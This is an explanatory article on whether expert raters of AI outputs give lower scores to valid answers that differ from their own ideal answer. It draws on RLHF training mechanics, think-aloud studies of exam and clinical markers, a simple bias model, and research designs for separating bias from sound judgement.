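# How experts' own ideal answers affect the way they score AI outputs

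## How expert judgements are collected and used to train models

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to judge what those programs write. The developers use these judgements in tests that compare models, and in training to move a model towards the kinds of answer that specialists rate highly. A specialist often knows how he or she would have answered the question, and may therefore give lower marks to an answer that is different but just as good.

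Suppose a cardiologist grades two chatbot answers about which drug a 50-year-old with high blood pressure and no other illness should take first. One recommends amlodipine and the other lisinopril. Both drugs are standard first treatments, and both answers give a correct starting dose, mention the common side effects and advise a follow-up visit. The cardiologist, who would have started this patient on amlodipine, gives that answer 5 out of 5 and the lisinopril answer 4. She may have deducted the point for a flaw that only a cardiologist would notice, or simply because she usually prescribes amlodipine.

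### Four forms of feedback

Besides scores like hers, developers collect expert feedback through written demonstrations, preference comparisons and rubrics. The expert's own answer plays a different role in each.

For a demonstration, the expert sees only a question and writes the answer a model ought to give, without scoring any outputs. OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour for such work, and each question took about two hours, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. One question asked the expert to compare methods for testing how variants in non-coding DNA affect gene expression, then make a recommendation that would fit a budget of under $50,000. Such a question may have more than one defensible answer, but the demonstration records only the one the expert chose.

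Experts can score a single answer to a question with a number, or they can compare two answers and pick the better one, sometimes adding how much better it is. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people do both. They gave 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course 720 contexts, each with two model-written responses. The students rated every response from 1 to 5. At a different time, they chose between the two responses, with "no preference" as a third option, and marked the winner as a little or much better.

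Developers mostly train on comparisons because they assume that people compare outputs more reliably than they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for this. They measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. The annotators were students working from deliberately loose instructions, so these figures may not apply to specialists with a detailed brief.

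A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or model uses to score an output. Some experts only apply rubrics, such as the contractors described in Fortune (2026) who use detailed ones to grade financial memos and legal briefs drafted by AI. Other experts write them. A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She joined several hundred people inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

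That order of work matters because criteria drawn from one ideal answer can require that answer's particular choices. A ten-point rubric for the blood pressure question might give four points for the choice of drug and two each for the dose, the side effects and the follow-up. Both answers can score 10 if the drug criterion is "recommends a standard first treatment", but if the criterion is "recommends amlodipine", the lisinopril answer can score at most 6, whoever applies the rubric.

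### From judgements to a training signal

Developers train a model directly on an expert's demonstration by adjusting the model's parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the expert's text more probable. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, makes one particular text the target. *REALM* (2026), a paper on training with annotators of uneven skill, describes it as the standard first step in fitting a model to what people want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts it with training on preferences, which works on whole responses and conveys which response is better without prescribing the exact words.

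Preferences need an intermediate step, since a model in training writes far more answers than any group of experts could read. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an output. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and human choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

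$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the amlodipine answer has a reward of 2 and the lisinopril answer a reward of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge will pick the amlodipine answer. Rewards of 7 and 6 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5.

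In training, the developer knows the experts' choices and has to find the rewards. The penalty, or loss, for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the expert chose. The loss is 0.31 for a probability of 0.73, 0.69 for 0.5, and 1.31 for 0.27. Adjusting the model's parameters to lower the average loss moves the rewards towards values that reproduce the experts' choices. So if cardiologists choose the amlodipine answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted difference between the two rewards will be close to 1, even if the answers are equally good and the correct difference is 0. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a habit that the raters share affects the rewards in the same way as a real difference in quality.

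Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards to train the model, which researchers call the policy and treat as a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy answers a large number of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. The method is attractive for tasks where quality is hard to specify, because nobody has to write out the right answer. Its weakness is that the policy improves at earning reward, which Lambert stresses is at best a proxy for what developers want. To restrain the process, developers usually penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting point.

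Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry formula. With a rubric, an automatic grader (a program, usually a language model, that scores outputs in place of a person) can check an answer against each criterion and add up the weights of the criteria it meets. The total serves as the reward.

Developers can also convert scores into comparisons by pairing answers whose scores differ. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested which pairs work best, using language models to score answers from 0 to 9. The most useful pairs had scores two or three points apart, with both answers at 8 or above where possible. Because language models gave the scores, the result isn't evidence about how cardiologists score, but it suggests that small gaps between good answers can matter a great deal in training.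 One point on a five-point scale is a quarter of the range, or about two points on the 0-to-9 scale, so answers the cardiologist scored 5 and 4 would make the sort of pair they recommend.

### From crowd workers to professionals

Crowd workers, members of the public who do small paid tasks online, used to do much of this labour, but language models have taken over a good part of it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of large-scale annotation, reviews work in which models often did better than individual crowd workers and compared well even with full crowdsourcing pipelines that included monitoring and label cleaning. It concludes that human effort should go to the difficult cases, where a little expert input can guide a model. Lambert similarly reports that in current practice, text generated by stronger models has largely replaced human demonstrations, except on some of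 the hardest reasoning problems, while people are still needed to establish what is true at the limit of models' abilities. Leading laboratories also still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Another problem with crowd work is that crowd workers now use chatbots. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen responses they thought were machine-written. The share who received such responses is probably higher, because more experienced researchers reported them more often (60% of those with more than five years' experience) and no reliable detector exists.

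The strongest reason for hiring professionals is probably that some tasks can't be checked automatically. Software suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run the code and check the result, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings became good at sounding clever without becoming dependable, and that AI companies responded by spending billions of dollars on professionals who could write down what makes work good.

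The resulting trade is large. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), its chief executive's announcement of a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. Far fewer work at any one time: about 30,000 contractors, who together receive more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Rates vary widely by field. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Experts also made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform that academic researchers have long used for crowd studies.

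Developers pay specialists because they can catch errors that crowd workers would miss. Specialists' training also gives them firmer views on how to do the job, so the move to professionals may have made the cardiologist's problem more common. This is a conjecture, and these figures on pay and numbers are not evidence for or against it.

### The question, and what it is not

The question is whether raters, when judging answers of equal quality, give lower scores to those further from their own ideal answer. A rater's ideal answer is the one they have in mind, or would have given, before or while judging an output, and it may never be written down. A reference answer is a written answer that a human or automatic grader receives as a standard of comparison. Reference bias means letting an output's closeness to an ideal or reference answer affect its score more than its quality justifies. A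 valid alternative is an output that differs from that answer but meets the task equally well, as the lisinopril answer does for the cardiologist if it has no hidden flaw.

Other habits of raters can produce the same scores of 5 and 4. One is severity, a rater's tendency to give low or high scores to all outputs alike. A severe cardiologist might give both answers 3 and a lenient one might give both 5, so severity creates a misleading difference only when different people grade the two answers. Having one person compare the answers removes this effect, and a developer can remove much of it from scores by subtracting each rater's average. Neither step corrects reference bias, because it lowers one answer's score and not the other's.

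Raters are also randomly inconsistent. When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's choices with the preferences implied by that student's own scores, the two matched exactly in only 60% of cases. Two different students making the comparison directly agreed 59% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a "no preference" on one side, and the change of format may explain some of them, but a single judgement can still establish little. Averaging over more ratings reduces random errors, but it doesn't reduce reference bias if the additional raters would all have prescribed amlodipine as well.

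Bias toward long or fluent text depends on the text itself. Lambert counts verbosity and formatting habits among the easier biases to detect and correct in preference data. A researcher can count words, or cut both answers to the same length and ask raters again. Reference bias also depends on the rater, so it should reverse between raters with opposite habits. If two answers recommend different drugs, one of them lisinopril, a cardiologist who usually starts patients on lisinopril should show the opposite gap in scores from one who usually starts them on the other drug.

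Such a reversal would rule out severity, chance and length as the whole explanation. It would also count against a plain defect in the answer as the cause, because careful cardiologists of either habit should take off a point for a defect. They should do so, for example, if the lisinopril answer left out the blood test of kidney function that normally follows a first prescription. But the reversal would not rule out sincere disagreement. The two cardiologists may differ about which drug protects such patients better, in which case each is scoring quality as he or she understands it. Distinguishing this from bias requires a measure of quality that does not come from the raters, such as a confirmed diagnosis, a patient's outcome or a program that runs. Without one, a study can establish that scores follow the rater's own answer, but not that the rater is wrong to prefer it.

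## How a rater's own answer enters the score

Most of what examiners do between reading an answer and writing down a mark is invisible, so researchers ask them to think aloud, saying everything they would normally say to themselves while marking. Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, did this with twelve experienced examiners of the GCSE, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. Six marked a mathematics paper and six a business studies paper. The examiners first marked three batches of scripts silently to get used to the questions, then marked up to five more scripts while thinking aloud.

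### Five marking strategies

Suto and Greatorex sorted what they heard into five strategies, which examiners often combined on a single question. In the simplest, matching, the examiner compares the number or word in a fixed spot, such as an answer line, with the one in the mark scheme, the exam board's guide to which answers earn marks. This is pattern recognition and requires no thought about meaning. A mathematics examiner who saw 61.49 where the scheme had £69.70 gave no marks and moved on.

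Scanning means searching the whole answer space for one detail. A business studies examiner looked for "Rea Aitkin, chairman" and gave two marks on seeing it. When the detail is harder to recognise, such as a step in a calculation, the examiner also has to read for meaning.

When evaluating, the examiner considers whether what the candidate wrote is true, accurate and logical. Suto and Greatorex list several things that can guide this judgement: the mark scheme, the examiner's own subject knowledge, teaching experience and past marking, advice from senior examiners, and a sense of what candidates typically write. An examiner's own idea of a good answer can therefore affect the mark even when a mark scheme exists.

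In the "no response" strategy, the examiner rechecks an apparently blank space and gives it 0. The examiner uses the remaining strategy, scrutinising, for answers they did not expect.

### Scrutinising an unexpected answer

Greatorex and Suto (2005), in *What goes through a marker's mind*, define scrutinising as trying to establish whether an unexpected answer is a valid alternative to the one in the mark scheme. Examiners always use it alongside or after another strategy. They reread the answer, perhaps several times, look for particular errors or inconsistencies, and try to work out how the candidate was thinking.

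One examiner found it unusual that a business studies candidate had named a Miss Singh as a decision-maker in a company. The examiner checked, found that she was the finance director, and accepted the answer because finance directors sometimes have a key influence on decisions. The examiner then looked for the candidate's reason, found "He deals with the finances", and gave two marks. Scrutiny can also confirm that an answer is bad. A mathematics examiner puzzled over a page of scattered percentages, worked out that the candidate was using trial and improvement because they couldn't divide, and gave no mark for method.

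If the business studies examiner had only scanned for the names that candidates usually give, the answer "Miss Singh" would have earned 0, and nobody looking at the marks afterwards could have told it apart from a blank. When a scan finds nothing, the examiner can either give no marks or look again in another way. Suto and Greatorex note that examiners vary a lot in how conscious they are of making that decision. Several of their interviewees worried that some examiners began to rely on quick judgement for particular questions before they were ready.

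In *Do examiners' approaches to marking change*, Greatorex (2006) looked for a shift in examiners' marking strategies over the course of a marking session. She interviewed four examiners by telephone three times each and sent a questionnaire to everyone marking the same small group of exams. Their reported use of the strategies changed little as they marked more scripts, although most of the larger changes went in the direction earlier research had predicted.

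An examiner can also scrutinise an answer and still mark it wrongly. The candidate received two marks for Miss Singh because this examiner believed that finance directors can be decision-makers. A colleague who believed that only the chairman decides could have been just as careful and given 0. A careful examiner will credit a valid alternative only if they know enough to recognise it, or if the candidate has written enough to persuade them.

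Questions that require examiners to scrutinise answers are harder to mark consistently. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) reports how often trained physics examiners gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner, who leads the marking. They agreed 99% of the time on questions that seemed to need only matching or simple scanning, and 78% of the time on questions that seemed to need more. The second group also included questions needing evaluation or a complex scan, so scrutinising alone may not explain the difference. Accuracy was also judged against one expert's marks, so an examiner who rightly accepted an alternative that the principal examiner had missed would count as inaccurate.

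The think-aloud recordings can't show how often examiners wrongly fail to look again, because an examiner who never thinks of doing so won't mention it. Greatorex and Suto also found no clear relationship between the strategies examiners used and how reliably they marked. This is weak evidence against the idea that one way of marking is always best, since the study had only six examiners per subject.

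### Doctors who rate trainees

GCSE examiners start from a written mark scheme, but a senior doctor who watches a trainee with a patient often has only a form with headings and a scale, and must decide what a good performance would have been. In *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011) studied how 44 doctors did this. The doctors taught trainees in 16 internal medicine programmes in the eastern United States. Each watched four recorded and two live consultations, in which other people played the patients and the trainees followed scripts written to show an unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior performance. After each consultation, the doctors scored seven areas of competence from 1 to 9, then explained their ratings to an interviewer.

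Many doctors used themselves as the standard, most often comparing the trainee with how they believed they practised. A doctor who watched a trainee walk in and announce bad news said, "I would never do that." Another hoped that, in the trainee's place, they would have asked the patient if anything else was on his mind, but was unsure whether it was fair to expect this of someone junior. Doctors also compared the trainee with other trainees, with practising colleagues, or with the care they would want as patients. Many switched between these standards during a single consultation. Doctors rarely referred to published frameworks for good consultations.

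The interviews show that doctors compare trainees with themselves, but not how much this lowers a trainee's score. Kogan and colleagues analysed a third of the interviews for themes, without estimating each theme's effect on the scores, and all 44 doctors came from one specialty in one region. Doctors who compare trainees with themselves also don't always penalise a different approach. A doctor might expect trainees to be as thorough as she is but accept many ways of being thorough. One of the 44 said that connecting with a patient is something "10 people can do in 10 different ways", and marked the trainee down for failing to connect in any way.

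Raters may also seldom compare a performance explicitly with how they would have done it. Meyer, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-clerkship EPA assessments*, asked nine teaching doctors to think aloud about two videos of medical students examining a patient. The researchers coded 764 remarks, of which 504 were about what the student did or seemed to be thinking. Only 20, or just under 3%, referred to the doctor's own opinion or preferred way of doing the task. For example, one doctor would have moved the patient to a chair. These remarks came up in six of the nine videos of students the doctors didn't know, but in only three of the nine videos of students they had taught. The count may miss some comparisons, because a doctor who calls a question "missing" may be comparing the student with his or her own habits without mentioning them.

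Doctors may also compare a trainee's reasoning with their own. For *Assessing clinical reasoning in the OSCE*, Régent, Thampy and Singh (2023) wrote a case of abdominal pain with several plausible diagnoses and recorded students explaining how they would rank them. Sixteen examiners thought aloud as they scored the recordings. They judged the students partly against their own illness scripts, which are doctors' mental outlines of how each disease usually appears. Some examiners form expectations before they see any students. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, a study of clinical exams, describes examiners who combined the exam instructions with their own clinical judgement to decide how students ought to perform. One examiner wrote extra scoring checklists the evening before the exam.

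Kogan and her colleagues also tested whether doctors' own ability was related to the ratings they gave, and published the results separately in *What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills* (2010). Each of the 44 doctors saw eight simulated patients and was scored on their own performance. The researchers then correlated these scores with the ratings the doctors had given the trainees in the four videos. Doctors who took better histories gave lower ratings for interviewing (r = −0.55) and organisation (r = −0.35). Doctors who scored higher on process, roughly how they conducted the consultation, gave lower ratings for interviewing (r = −0.41), physical examination (r = −0.42) and organisation (r = −0.36). Years of experience made no detectable difference to the ratings.

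A correlation of −0.55 is large for this kind of research, and means that differences in the doctors' history-taking could statistically account for about 30% of the variation in their interviewing ratings. But with only 44 doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to −0.30, and the interval for the correlation of −0.35 nearly reaches zero. In an earlier conference report on 43 of the doctors, Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) had hypothesised that better clinicians would be stricter, and found a correlation of −0.49 for history-taking and interviewing after allowing for teaching experience.

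The result has at least three possible explanations. Skilled doctors may notice real faults that others miss, be stricter with everyone, or take marks off because the trainee works differently from them. The last is reference bias, and the correlation doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

### A simple model of a score

A simple equation helps to keep these explanations apart:

$$S = Q - \lambda D - s + \varepsilon$$

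$S$ is the score and $Q$ is the output's quality. $D$ is the output's distance from the rater's ideal answer, which could be the number of choices on which the two differ. $\lambda$ measures reference bias, the number of points the rater unjustifiably takes off for each unit of distance. $s$ is the rater's severity, which is the same for every output, and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

Suppose two outputs both have a quality of 8. Output A is exactly what the rater would have written, so its distance is 0. Output B differs in three harmless ways, so its distance is 3. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and we ignore severity and noise, A scores 8 and B scores 8 − 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. A rater with a severity of 1 would give them 7 and 5.5, so the gap would still be 1.5 points.

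Asking one rater to compare the outputs is equivalent to subtracting one score from the other:

$$S_A - S_B = (Q_A - Q_B) - \lambda(D_A - D_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

Severity cancels out because the same rater applied it to both outputs, but reference bias remains. With equal quality and no noise, the difference is 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 3) = 1.5 points in favour of A. If the choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula and these points are on the same scale as its rewards, the rater will pick A about 82% of the time instead of the correct 50%. The bias can also reverse a correct ranking. If a real defect lowered A's quality to 7, A would still score half a point higher than B.

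Adding a second rater helps only if their ideal answer differs from the first rater's. A rater who would have written B gives A 6.5 and B 8, so both outputs average 7.25 across the two raters. But a third output, also of quality 8 and at a distance of 3 from both ideal answers, would get 6.5 from each rater. A panel whose members have different ideal answers can therefore score those answers fairly and still undervalue one that none of them would have written.

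In real scores, reference bias is hard to distinguish from noise. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* (Roduta Roberts, Cook and Chao, 2020) analysed the scores of 95 occupational therapy students, each rated independently by two assessors. The largest source of variation was differences between the students. The next largest was a term that combines random error with interactions involving the assessor, such as one assessor rating a particular student's reasoning lower than a colleague did. Reference bias would appear in this term because it depends on both the rater and the output, but so would an assessor's lapse of attention. The analysis can't separate the two because no assessor scored the same student twice.

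The equation also simplifies a good deal. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two medical answers, and a rater may care far more about a different drug than about a different order of paragraphs. Raters may also ignore small departures from their own answer and penalise large ones heavily, in which case a single $\lambda$ won't describe them.

### When disagreement is evidence of error

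A rater can mark down an answer for differing from their own without being biased. When a question has only one right answer, two conflicting answers can't both be right, so disagreement with a competent expert is evidence against an answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the expert and the AI are each right.

Suppose an expert and a model independently answer 1,000 such questions and never give the same wrong answer, so they agree only when both are right. The table shows the results for two pairs of accuracies.

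| | Expert right 90%, model right 70% | Expert right 70%, model right 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, so they agree | 630 | 665 |
| Only the expert right | 270 | 35 |
| Only the model right | 70 | 285 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 30 | 15 |
| Model right when they disagree | 70 of 370 (19%) | 285 of 335 (85%) |

If $p$ is the expert's accuracy and $q$ is the model's, the last row comes from this formula:

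$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}$$

If an expert is right 90% of the time and a model 70%, a disagreement between them lowers the chance that the model is right from 70% to about 19%. An expert who hasn't been able to check the answer any other way could sensibly give it a low mark. If the expert is right 70% of the time and the model 95%, the model is still right in about 85% of disagreements and the expert in about 10%, so marking the model down for disagreeing will usually penalise a correct answer. In general, when the two disagree, the model is more likely than the expert to be right if its overall accuracy is higher.

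If the expert and the AI sometimes make the same mistake, their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Both may also do worse on hard questions, in which case the expert's accuracy over a whole test is a poor guide to how often the expert is right when they disagree.

Having several valid answers changes the calculation more. In the earlier example, the expert is right 90% of the time and the model 70%. If every question has two equally good answers, and the expert and the model each pick either answer equally often when they are right, they give different answers on 315 of the 630 questions that both get right. This raises the number of disagreements to 685, and the model is right in 385 of them, or 56%. An expert who assumes there is only one right answer would put the model's chance of being right in a disagreement at 19%. If there are so many valid answers that the two never choose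 the same one, they disagree on every question, so disagreement carries no information about whether the model is right, and its chance of being right is still 70%.

The cardiologist from the blood pressure example would therefore have good reason to be suspicious if a chatbot disagreed with her about which artery was blocked on a scan, but much less reason if it chose a different standard drug. Her suspicion about the artery should last only until she can recheck the scan. If the chatbot was right, its disagreement with her first reading is no longer a reason to take off a mark.

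Experts may also disagree about quality because some know more about one part of it. Roduta Roberts and colleagues describe two views of differences between assessors. One treats them as inconsistency that training should reduce, and the other as the useful contribution of people with different expertise. *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical teachers, takes a middle position. It traces assessors' personal criteria to their training and years of practice, but says these criteria may still be helpful if strong clinical evidence supports them. For example, a specialist in patient communication who gives low marks for poor listening may be judging by her own habits and still be right to do so.

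Answers far from the rater's own may really be worse on average, especially if the rater is good at the job, so a tendency for them to get low scores in ordinary data isn't an estimate of $\lambda$. Measuring the bias requires a design that separates distance from quality.

### Designs that can separate bias from sound judgement

A researcher can randomly give half the raters one valid reference answer and the other half a different one, then have all of them score the same outputs. Any systematic difference between the groups' scores must then come from the reference. If the amlodipine answer scores higher among raters given an amlodipine reference, and the lisinopril answer scores higher among those given a lisinopril reference, closeness to the reference is affecting scores beyond what quality justifies. The two references must be equally good, or raters may learn something true from one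 of them. The design also measures the effect of an answer supplied by someone else, which may be weaker or stronger than the effect of a rater's own answer.

To study how raters' own views affect their scores, a researcher can have raters with different beliefs score the same output. A simple way is to recruit people with opposite views, such as cardiologists who usually start patients on different drugs, and check whether their scores differ in the direction of those views. But these people may also differ in training or knowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the beliefs at random, for instance by teaching a random half of a group of new doctors to start with amlodipine and the other half to start with lisinopril. This is harder to arrange, and a few hours of teaching may not produce the attachment that comes from twenty years of practice.

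Another approach is to have raters score several answers already known to be valid, such as programs that pass the same thorough tests or treatments that trials have found equally effective. If raters consistently give the less familiar answers lower marks, they are misjudging quality, even if they sincerely believe those answers are worse. Only this design directly tests whether the raters' preference is justified. Its weakness is that the tests or trials may miss real differences in quality. For example, two programs can pass the same tests while one is much easier to maintain, and a rater may prefer it for that reason.

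Finally, researchers can record each rater's answer before showing them any outputs. The same output will be close to some raters' answers and far from others', so researchers can estimate $\lambda$ even if the outputs differ in quality. Suppose output B has a defect, so that A's quality is 8 and B's is 7. A rater who wrote A in advance and has a severity of 1 gives A 7 and B 4.5, so A's lead is 2.5. A rater who wrote B in advance and has a severity of 0 gives A 6.5 and B 7, so A's lead is −0.5. The average of the two leads is (2.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1, which is the true difference in quality. Half the difference between them is (2.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.5, which is the effect of three units of distance, so $\lambda$ is 0.5.

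The arithmetic works only if both raters notice the defect and give it the same weight. If they genuinely disagree about quality, the estimate will include that disagreement too, so the design is most informative with outputs that independent evidence has already shown to be equally good. Writing an answer may also make raters more attached to it. A control group that scores the outputs without writing an answer first would show whether writing one changes the scores.

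## Evidence from the marking of exams and essays

An essay has no fixed right answer, so a reader's own idea of good writing can easily affect the grade. To find out why readers disagree, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 distinguished readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers did not try to make them grade alike, because they wanted to see how the readers' opinions differed when nobody controlled the grading.

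When 53 readers graded the papers on a scale of nine grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. These figures make the disagreement look greater than it was, because a large group will produce a few odd grades for almost any paper. If each reader has a 5% chance of giving a particular grade, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 53 will give it.

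The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better guide. Squaring it gives about 0.10, so one reader's grades typically account for about a tenth of the variation in another's. Differences in severity can't explain the low correlation, because if one reader graded every paper two steps lower than another, their grades would still correlate perfectly.

### Schools of thought about good writing

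Diederich and colleagues looked for patterns in the disagreement by using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few shared influences that could have produced a table of correlations. Their 53 readers formed 1,378 pairs, each with its own correlation, but four readers are enough to show the idea. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's grades correlate at 0.6, that Cat's and Dan's do too, and that every other pair correlates at 0.2. The simplest explanation is that all four share a general standard, which accounts for 20% of the variation in each reader's grades. On this explanation, Ann and Bob also share a second standard, and Cat and Dan a third, each accounting for another 40% of the variation in that pair's grades. Ann's and Bob's grades then correlate at 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, while Ann's and Cat's correlate at 0.2 because they share only the general standard. The remaining 40% of each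 reader's variation is unrelated to anyone else's grades.

The real readers agreed substantially on which papers were good. Five "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences in their standards. But more than half of the variability in grades was random or due to preferences peculiar to one reader.

*Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), a review of Diederich's career, names the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor, which is roughly the personal quality of the writing. The names came from the readers' comments as well as their grades. Readers in the ideas school cared most about what the student had to say, and those in the mechanics school cared most about grammar, punctuation and spelling.

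These schools can produce a pattern that looks just like reference bias. Suppose one essay deserves 8 for ideas and 4 for mechanics, and another deserves 4 for ideas and 8 for mechanics. A reader who gives ideas three-quarters of the weight scores the first essay 7 and the second 5, while a reader who gives mechanics three-quarters of the weight scores them 5 and 7. The two readers prefer different essays, as two cardiologists who prescribe different drugs might prefer different answers, but neither reader has thought about the essay they would have written themselves. The readers in the 1961 study didn't write their own papers before grading, so we can't tell from their grades whether any of them also preferred essays like the ones they would have written. An ideal essay shared by several readers would show up as a school, but one held by a single reader couldn't be separated from the rest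 of the unexplained half of the variation.

Working in the same profession did little to give readers a common standard. Readers in each field, such as the lawyers, agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. Lawyers might agree more about a legal brief than about a freshman essay, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts from one field share an ideal answer.

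The evidence that readers share a core of agreement is stronger than the evidence that they divide into schools. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) applied the same kind of analysis to 20 readers and 38 essays. Torgerson and Green found one large general factor and three weak ones, which they thought might be due to chance. Several scholars of writing, including Haswell, have also criticised the 1961 study for reducing readers' responses to a handful of factors. Diederich later turned the factors into a scale of eight weighted criteria, an ancestor of today's rubrics. Haswell argues that Diederich meant it as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to give a paper a single score.

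### Marking against a "definitive" mark

An exam board can't leave its examiners as free as Diederich's readers, because pupils' grades shouldn't depend on who marks their work. *Marking consistency metrics*, a report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes how the boards check examiners' marking. Before marking starts, one or more senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then slip these answers, known as seeds, into ordinary examiners' work, typically at a rate of about 5%. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds and can't see the definitive marks. An examiner whose mark is too far from the definitive one may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

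The boards' records for summer 2017 gave Rhead and colleagues 16.4 million cases in which they could compare two marks for the same answer, nearly all of them from seeds. They used these to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the definitive grade, meaning the grade that would follow from the definitive marks. For each question, they calculated the mean and variance of the difference between the examiners' marks and the definitive one. They then added these up over all the questions in a qualification:

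$$\mu = \sum_i \mu_i \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

Adding the variances assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is reasonable when different examiners mark them. Ten questions with a variance of 1.6 each would give a total variance of 16, or a standard deviation of 4 marks.

The last step is to compare this spread with the grade boundaries, assuming a normal distribution. If a grade runs from 60 to 69 marks and examiners are neither severe nor lenient on average, a candidate whose definitive mark is 65 has about a 79% chance of receiving the right grade. A candidate whose definitive mark is 60 has only a 54% chance, because a slightly low mark is enough to lower the grade. Rhead and colleagues averaged these chances over the marks that candidates actually got.

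The chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 in every qualification.

Grade boundaries, as well as marking, affect the gap between the two subjects. If the grade in the example ran from 60 to 79, a candidate in the middle of it would have a 99% chance of getting the definitive grade from the same examiners. But Rhead and colleagues think much of the difference between subjects comes from the questions, since mathematics papers mostly consist of short questions with an objectively correct answer.

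The 0.52 figure also doesn't mean that 48% of the grades were wrong, because some answers may have more than one legitimate mark and the boards' systems record only one. An examiner who gives a defensible 7 where the senior examiner gave 8 counts as inconsistent. Rhead and colleagues say that the probability of getting any legitimate mark would be somewhat higher, though they had no data to work out how much. The definitive mark can also be wrong, and they suggest this may be the case for seeds where most examiners agree on a different mark.

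Newspaper reports don't always make this distinction clear. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* (2026) describes new research suggesting that many thousands of pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. It is unfair for a pupil's result to depend on who marks the paper, but the comparison doesn't establish that the senior examiner was right each time.

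Appeals come closer to counting real errors, because reviewers are supposed to change a mark only if the first examiner applied the mark scheme incorrectly. In about 330,000 grade challenges in 2024, reviewers found 220,000 marking errors and changed almost 75,000 grades, according to figures from the exam critic Dennis Sherwood published by EdCentral. These aren't typical papers, since people mostly challenge grades they think are wrong. Sherwood (2026) complains in *How many exam grades include marking errors?* that Ofqual doesn't publish the share of all grades that contain marking errors.

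Seeding can also spread a principal examiner's bias, which the consistency figures don't measure. If the principal examiner undervalues an unusual but valid approach, examiners who credit it will give marks that differ from the definitive ones and may have to retrain. If they then start to undervalue it too, the consistency figures will improve even though more examiners share the bias.

### Separating error from legitimate disagreement

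In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues at Ofqual tried to find out how much disagreement between examiners is legitimate. They used exam papers from summer 2016 that schools had sent back for a review of the marking. They recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, three for biology and four for English language, and gave each group 100 papers. Every examiner marked 50 of them from clean copies and reviewed the other 50 with the original marks and comments visible, changing a mark only if it was an error. If examiners working from clean copies gave an answer a wide range of marks, but reviewers left the original mark unchanged, the disagreement was probably a legitimate difference of opinion.

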